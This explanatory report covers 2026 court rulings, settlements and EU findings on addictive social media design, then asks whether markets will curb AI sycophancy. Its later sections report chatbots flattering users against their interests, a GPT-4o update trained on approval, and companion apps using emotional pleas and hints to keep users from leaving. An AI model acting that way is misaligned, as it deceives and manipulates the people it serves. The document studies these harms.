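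The evidence included Meta's own research. A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on the app. Another, from August 2022, found that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Damon McCoy, an expert witness, testified that people at Meta regarded autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs".

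The judge also accepted an estimate, drawn from a state survey of young people, that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Estimates like this are more open to dispute than the internal documents because they depend on the assumption that social media explains the difference between children who use it more and those who use it less. They also cover all social media, not just Meta's apps or any one feature. Randomized trials avoid that assumption, and the large deactivation experiment found small average effects, but it studied adults and lasted only a few weeks. Meta's expert criticized the state's analysis, but the judge found his presentation of the data incomplete.

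On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ruled for the state. He held that the two apps were a public nuisance, since "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement" even when that harms teenagers, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment, and to make several changes for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- no push notifications between 10 pm and 7 am, or during school hours, apart from messages from people they are connected to and urgent alerts
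- no visible "like" counts, unless a parent allows them
- no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined

He did not order Meta to change infinite scroll, autoplay or its ranking algorithm, even though he agreed that such features contribute to problematic use. One reason was that an order about ranking or scrolling would directly affect how Meta presents content, so it might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. Suing over design had allowed the state to win despite these protections, but they still limited the remedies it could get.

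His other reason was that rival apps have the same features, so forcing only Meta to drop them could damage its business without fixing the problem. He concluded that changes to features used across an industry "require legislative or executive branch action". Ichihashi and Kim's model of competition for attention also gives reason to worry about restricting only one company.

The 90-hour monthly limit allows about three hours a day. According to data shown at trial, the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook alone, or 145 hours a month. The limit would cut their use by more than a third, but it would not affect a teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps. Meta said it would appeal, and Huamani and Schuettler report that the company had no deadline for introducing the changes.

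### Meta's settlement with the states

In the biggest case, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 over harm to children. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide the states' claims without a trial because the two sides disputed the facts about deception and harmful design, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Her ruling meant the states had enough evidence for a trial, but it did not settle whether they were right. Meta settled after eight days, before the jury reached a verdict.

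Meta agreed to pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. The minimum equals about 19 days of Meta's advertising revenue at its spring 2026 rate. Meta had already recorded a $2.4 billion charge for legal costs in the second quarter, when its net income fell by 8%.

Meta's court-enforceable changes for users aged 13 to 17 are more substantial than any that followed a leak. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, lists a combined two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram and a block on access between midnight and 6 am. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that full-screen pauses interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and that notices appear after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling.

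Meta's two-hour limit is a correction in the sense used here because it stops the session and teenagers can't dismiss it. But they can still scroll without interruption until they reach it. In TikTok's experiment, teenagers averaged about 108 minutes a day, and if their use of Meta's apps is similar, a typical teenager will rarely reach the limit. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. Parents can also loosen the restrictions once they link their account to their child's, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group.

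The settlement restricts autoplay and the personalized feed much less. Teenagers will be able to switch off autoplay, and Meta must offer them an optional chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow. Infinite scroll is among the features the settlement does not address, according to Jennifer King, a Stanford privacy researcher quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A chronological feed may run out of new posts sooner than one full of strangers' videos, but Instagram's experience with optional break reminders suggests that few teenagers will choose it.

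Meta has a year to start checking users' ages, and in that first year its own methods may wrongly classify up to 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. EFF objects that adults will have to undergo age checks without any benefit, and that useful tools such as time limits should be available to people of any age on their own terms. Adults in the *Digital Addiction* experiment wanted limits on their own use, which supports offering the tools to everyone. The privacy objection to age checks is harder to answer, because any rule that applies only to minors requires some way of identifying them.

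New Mexico was not part of the settlement, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the terms fell short of what his state had won in court. He mentioned New Mexico's ban on sexualized chatbot conversations with minors and its stronger safeguards against predatory adults. However, the settlement limits teenagers' time more strictly. It allows two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, compared with 90 hours a month in New Mexico, and teenagers can't save unused hours for the weekend.

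If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept comparable rules, the settlement's daily limit falls to 60 minutes on each platform, the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am, and Meta pays the states more. This addresses the New Mexico judge's concern about teenagers switching apps. Scientific American quotes the argument that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", and research on adults who cut their Facebook use found much the same. The arrangement also suits Meta, which doesn't want to be the only company with a time limit. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra terms would take effect, since the other companies were not part of the case, according to the Daily Journal. She approved the settlement the day she received it, saying she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

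An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and will report to a committee of state attorneys general. This improves on the outside tests of Teen Accounts, in which researchers had to pose as teenagers. But Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of technology safety specialists, expects the public to see little of the underlying data.

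The settlement does not end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta may succeed in pushing the industry towards strict age checks but will fail to stop the other cases.

### The European Commission's cases

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to physical and mental health, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring evidence or by choosing a remedy that doesn't work, and regulators don't have to find an injured user and prove what caused the injury. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

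The Commission applied this test to TikTok in preliminary findings on 6 February 2026. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) also describes TikTok's screen-time tools as ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and says parental controls take time and skill to set up. The finding on screen-time tools is consistent with TikTok's own test, in which the 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by 1.4%.

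The Commission then said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, a kind of change the New Mexico judge would not call for. It suggested disabling infinite scroll "over time", adding effective breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommendation system. "Over time" could mean phasing the feature out, or stopping the feed after somebody has scrolled for a while. The second reading would affect only long sessions.

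On 10 July 2026 the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It named the same four features and found that Meta's existing measures had failed to deal with the risks. Unlike the American settlement, both European cases concern adults as well as minors, so they could lead to changes for all users in the EU.

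The TikTok findings are based on the company's internal data and documents, but both sets of findings are the conclusions of the body bringing the case. A company can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision.

In November 2026 the Commission told TikTok to change its For You feed, this time over what it called a "rabbit hole effect". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that officials thought the algorithm risked showing harmful content to children and vulnerable users, and that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". This demand concerns what the algorithm picks, so TikTok could comply and keep its endless feed.

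### Laws on minors' feeds and accounts

State legislatures had begun to act before the New Mexico judge said the matter was theirs to decide. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that bar platforms from using minors' personal data to rank their feeds without a parent's consent. These laws restrict personalization but do not ban infinite scroll, so a platform could comply by showing posts in chronological order and still let minors scroll until the posts ran out.

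Technology companies challenged California's law as a restriction on speech, but a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. PPC Land reports that on 5 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta and TikTok, finding that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. The next day, the New Mexico judge concluded that an order about ranking would probably violate the First Amendment. Until higher courts settle the question, states can't be sure that laws regulating feeds will survive.

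Australia restricted accounts instead of features. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Australian officials said in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms, because one child may have had several accounts, and others may have opened new ones with a false age or kept watching videos without logging in. The law also did not correct the design, since a 16-year-old gets the same feed as before. France approved a ban for under-15s in July 2026.

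### What had changed by December 2026

None of these verdicts, settlements or preliminary findings had removed infinite scroll from a social media feed or turned autoplay off by default. The firmest rule on autoplay was still Britain's ban on it in online slots.

| Date | Where and for whom | Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Great Britain, everyone playing online slots | No autoplay | In force |
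| September 2024 | Instagram users under 18 | Notifications muted at night by default | In force |
| 10 December 2025 | Australia, children under 16 | No accounts on major platforms | In force; feeds unchanged for older users |
| 6 February and 10 July 2026 | EU, users of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram | None yet | Preliminary findings against infinite scroll and autoplay |
| 25 March 2026 | Los Angeles, one plaintiff | None; $6 million in damages | Under appeal |
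| 6 August 2026 | New Mexico, Facebook and Instagram users under 18 | Fewer notifications, hidden "like" counts, 90 hours a month | Ordered, with no deadline; Meta planned to appeal |
| 26 August 2026 | 47 states, Washington DC and some territories, Facebook and Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | Two hours a day, night block, pauses | Binding on Meta; age checks due within a year |
| 26 August 2026 | The same users | Option to turn off autoplay or leave the personalized feed | Optional; chronological feed due about the end of December |

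## How far the record applies to AI that pleases its users

Infinite scroll was about 20 years old when the European Commission suggested that TikTok disable it. Chatbots that agree too readily with their users are much newer but raise a similar worry, since people may like a flattering answer when they read it and be worse off for it later. The history of feeds and slot machines is a good guide to these systems only if the same obstacles keep customers from correcting them. Many of those obstacles apply to companion apps, but far fewer apply to tools that businesses buy.

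### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic chatbot might drop a correct answer because the user objects, or tell someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind social sycophancy. It is harder to catch because there is usually no fact to check it against.

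Nobody has to design this behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in one stage of training, a model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals concern accuracy or safety, and others concern whether users like the response. As a simplified example, suppose the company gives user approval a weight of w:

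reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

In an example with invented numbers, an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. The total reward gives approval a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w. If w is 0.5, the honest answer earns 0.75 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours honesty. If w is 0.7, they earn 0.69 and 0.74, so training favours flattery.

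In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had also tested it with a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it, and the company released the update on the strength of those results.

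Slot machine makers chose to have their machines celebrate losses, whereas an AI company can end up with a flattering model while sincerely trying to please people. The company can see what users choose but can't tell whether they are glad they chose it, like the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example who sees that a guest ate the chips.

### Whether people prefer the flattering answer

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or criticized what they had done.

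People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The flattery also harms the other person in the quarrel, who is less likely to get an apology and has no say in which chatbot the user picks.

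The critical version was harsh, though. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather not talk to an AI like that, so preferring the alternative doesn't show that users like flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a flattering AI, a challenging AI and a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Participants tried the three without labels and in random order, then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI tended to say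 it gave the most objective advice.

In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The effect is small, but a user would be unlikely to trace this kind of delayed harm to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that one conversation with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more than one with the neutral AI did. Some of the effect in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the critical AI changing people's minds.

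More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people each use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They also measured each version's accuracy on factual questions when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
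|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| Ordinary model | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Told to flatter strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary model |

A fourth, mildly flattering version also did no better with users than the ordinary one. So a company would gain little by making this model more flattering, but might lose some goodwill by making it more accurate. Each version had only about 50 users in each task, so the study could easily have missed modest differences. Users changed their opinions about equally often with each version, and their emails were about equally good.

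Data from real use are consistent with the choices people made in the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or take personal decisions out of the user's hands, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and people who rate their chats may not be typical users.

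All of these studies measure what people say or click soon after a conversation. None shows whether users of a less flattering assistant would cancel their subscriptions, which matters more to a company deciding what to sell.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular ones by having GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to delay the user's exit. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, never used these tactics, so the technology does not make them inevitable. Flourish focuses on wellbeing,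 belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could then keep chatting or leave. In another, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

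| The chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Messages the user then sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a written description | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

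All five tactics kept people talking. The hint worked by making them curious and the cruder tactics partly by making them angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

The last column is the most relevant to market correction. Customers said they would abandon an app that grabbed or begged, but the hint, which kept them longest, put them off no more than a polite farewell did. A company that tests its messages could drop the ones that offend people and keep the hint. Customers would then have made the app more polite, but it would still be designed to keep them from leaving. However, the hint kept people for only about 80 seconds longer than the neutral farewell, and it may lose its effect on someone who hears it every night.

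### Money, memory and the speed of change

Social media companies sell attention to advertisers, so an extra minute of scrolling earns them money and costs them little. Chatbot replies take more computing, and a subscriber pays the same fee however long they talk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. A subscriber who gets 500 replies leaves the company $15, while one who gets 2,500 costs it $5 more than they pay. The company wants its subscribers to renew but has no reason to want longer conversations. Flattery could still increase renewals, since people say they are more likely to return to a flattering model.

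Businesses that buy AI for their staff have better reasons to avoid AI that flatters. A programming assistant that praises faulty code costs the buyer money, and the buyer can test several products before signing a contract. The manager also chooses in advance and for somebody else, so present bias has little influence. Companion apps are at the other extreme. De Freitas and colleagues report that these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, advertising, and revenue from purchases and advertising can grow with use.

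Leaving a chatbot is also easier than leaving a social network, because users don't need their friends to leave with them. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among TikTok users mostly doesn't exist for chatbots. But an assistant that remembers someone's work, health and family is more useful to them than a new one, and this advantage grows the longer they stay. OpenAI says that memory has also made flattery worse in some cases. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' data kept "memory files" to preserve a relationship from one session to the next, and such files might make it possible to switch assistants. Attachment doesn't depend entirely on memory, however. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt better understood by the flattering AI as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of their conversations.

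A company can change a model much faster than it can replace thousands of betting machines. This makes a flaw easy to correct, but the correction is also easy to reverse, and the next round of training may bring the flaw back without anyone intending it.

A bigger obstacle for regulators is that there is no single feature to ban. An inspector can check a stake limit, but agreement is wrong only when the user is wrong, and on personal questions people can dispute whether the user was. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to audit models for sycophancy before release. That is feasible, since researchers already run such tests, but a company could train its model to pass the audit and leave it flattering elsewhere. The farewell tactics would be much easier to prohibit because they occur at an identifiable moment, and the two people who classified the replies agreed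 almost every time.

### Complaints in both directions

OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its model more flattering on Friday 25 April 2025. It began restoring the previous version that Monday, which took about a day. User complaints helped persuade it to do so, but the flaw was unusually visible because it appeared within two days and users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

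People get no such before-and-after comparison with ordinary sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with many people who were in the wrong, and the GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, months before the bad update. More than a year after the rollback, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini in Naveed and Fain's study still often gave way under pressure. OpenAI had removed the excess that people noticed, but a milder form of the problem remained.

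Users complained in the other direction in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and the company brought the old model back as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, while 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. Many of the protesters objected to losing a choice they had paid for, and people can like a warm manner without wanting false praise. But backlash can evidently push a company towards the more pleasing product. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 anyway, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and protest continued.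 *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts from the movement and found that about 11% concerned petitions and other collective action.

### Character.AI and the companion chatbot laws

Character.AI, which lets people chat with millions of invented characters, faced the most serious complaints. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* recounts that several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In November 2025, about a year after the first of these lawsuits, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a substantial change for minors, made under legal pressure, but the product stayed the same for adults.

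Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, puts more weight on the costs. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to keep the platform running through a court-supervised sale and would otherwise wind it down.

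Character.AI failed because its engaged users did not bring in enough money to cover its costs, and lawsuits and regulators added to the strain. This is not evidence that customers punished a harmful design, since the same court filing describes a "large and engaged user base". The failure shows other companies how expensive a lawsuit can be, but a company with cheaper computing could run a very similar app at a profit.

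American states have since passed laws aimed at chatbots for children. California's first companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, required operators to remind minors every three hours to take a break, which this report counts as only a label. In September 2026 the state passed a package of stricter laws, which limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, Adam's Law, lets operators either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The second option would also cover adults, whom Meta's settlement with the states does not cover.

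New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or hold lewd conversations (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Legislators have therefore been able to identify and prohibit specific chatbot behaviours. They acted within a few years of these apps becoming popular, much sooner than they did with social media feeds. Nobody yet knows how well companies will comply, and Belgium's experience with its loot box ban is a reason to check.

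### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

An optimist would expect the market to correct AI design better than it corrected social media feeds. Users can switch to another AI without their friends having to switch too, a company can fix a bad model in a day, and the businesses that pay for AI want correct answers. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more often than for any other quality in AI. If more flattery doesn't win more approval, AI companies also have little reason to compete by adding it, as social media companies did with endless short videos.

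The pessimist's best reply is that people who want an honest assistant may not notice that they lack one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", and knowing that the advice came from an AI didn't protect them from its influence. A rival marketed as honest would offer customers something they thought they already had, and it might seem less pleasant from the first conversation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

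The view that markets will correct flattery is more convincing for business tools, where a flattering mistake eventually costs the buyer money. The history of feeds and slot machines applies most closely to companion apps, which can earn more from extra use and have already found ways to delay users' goodbyes without making them resentful. The record is harder to apply to personal advice from general assistants. People seeking such advice are poorly placed to spot flattery, but they often use models that companies also sell to businesses. Business customers' demand for accuracy may make those models more honest with everyone, unless companies train a more agreeable version for consumers.
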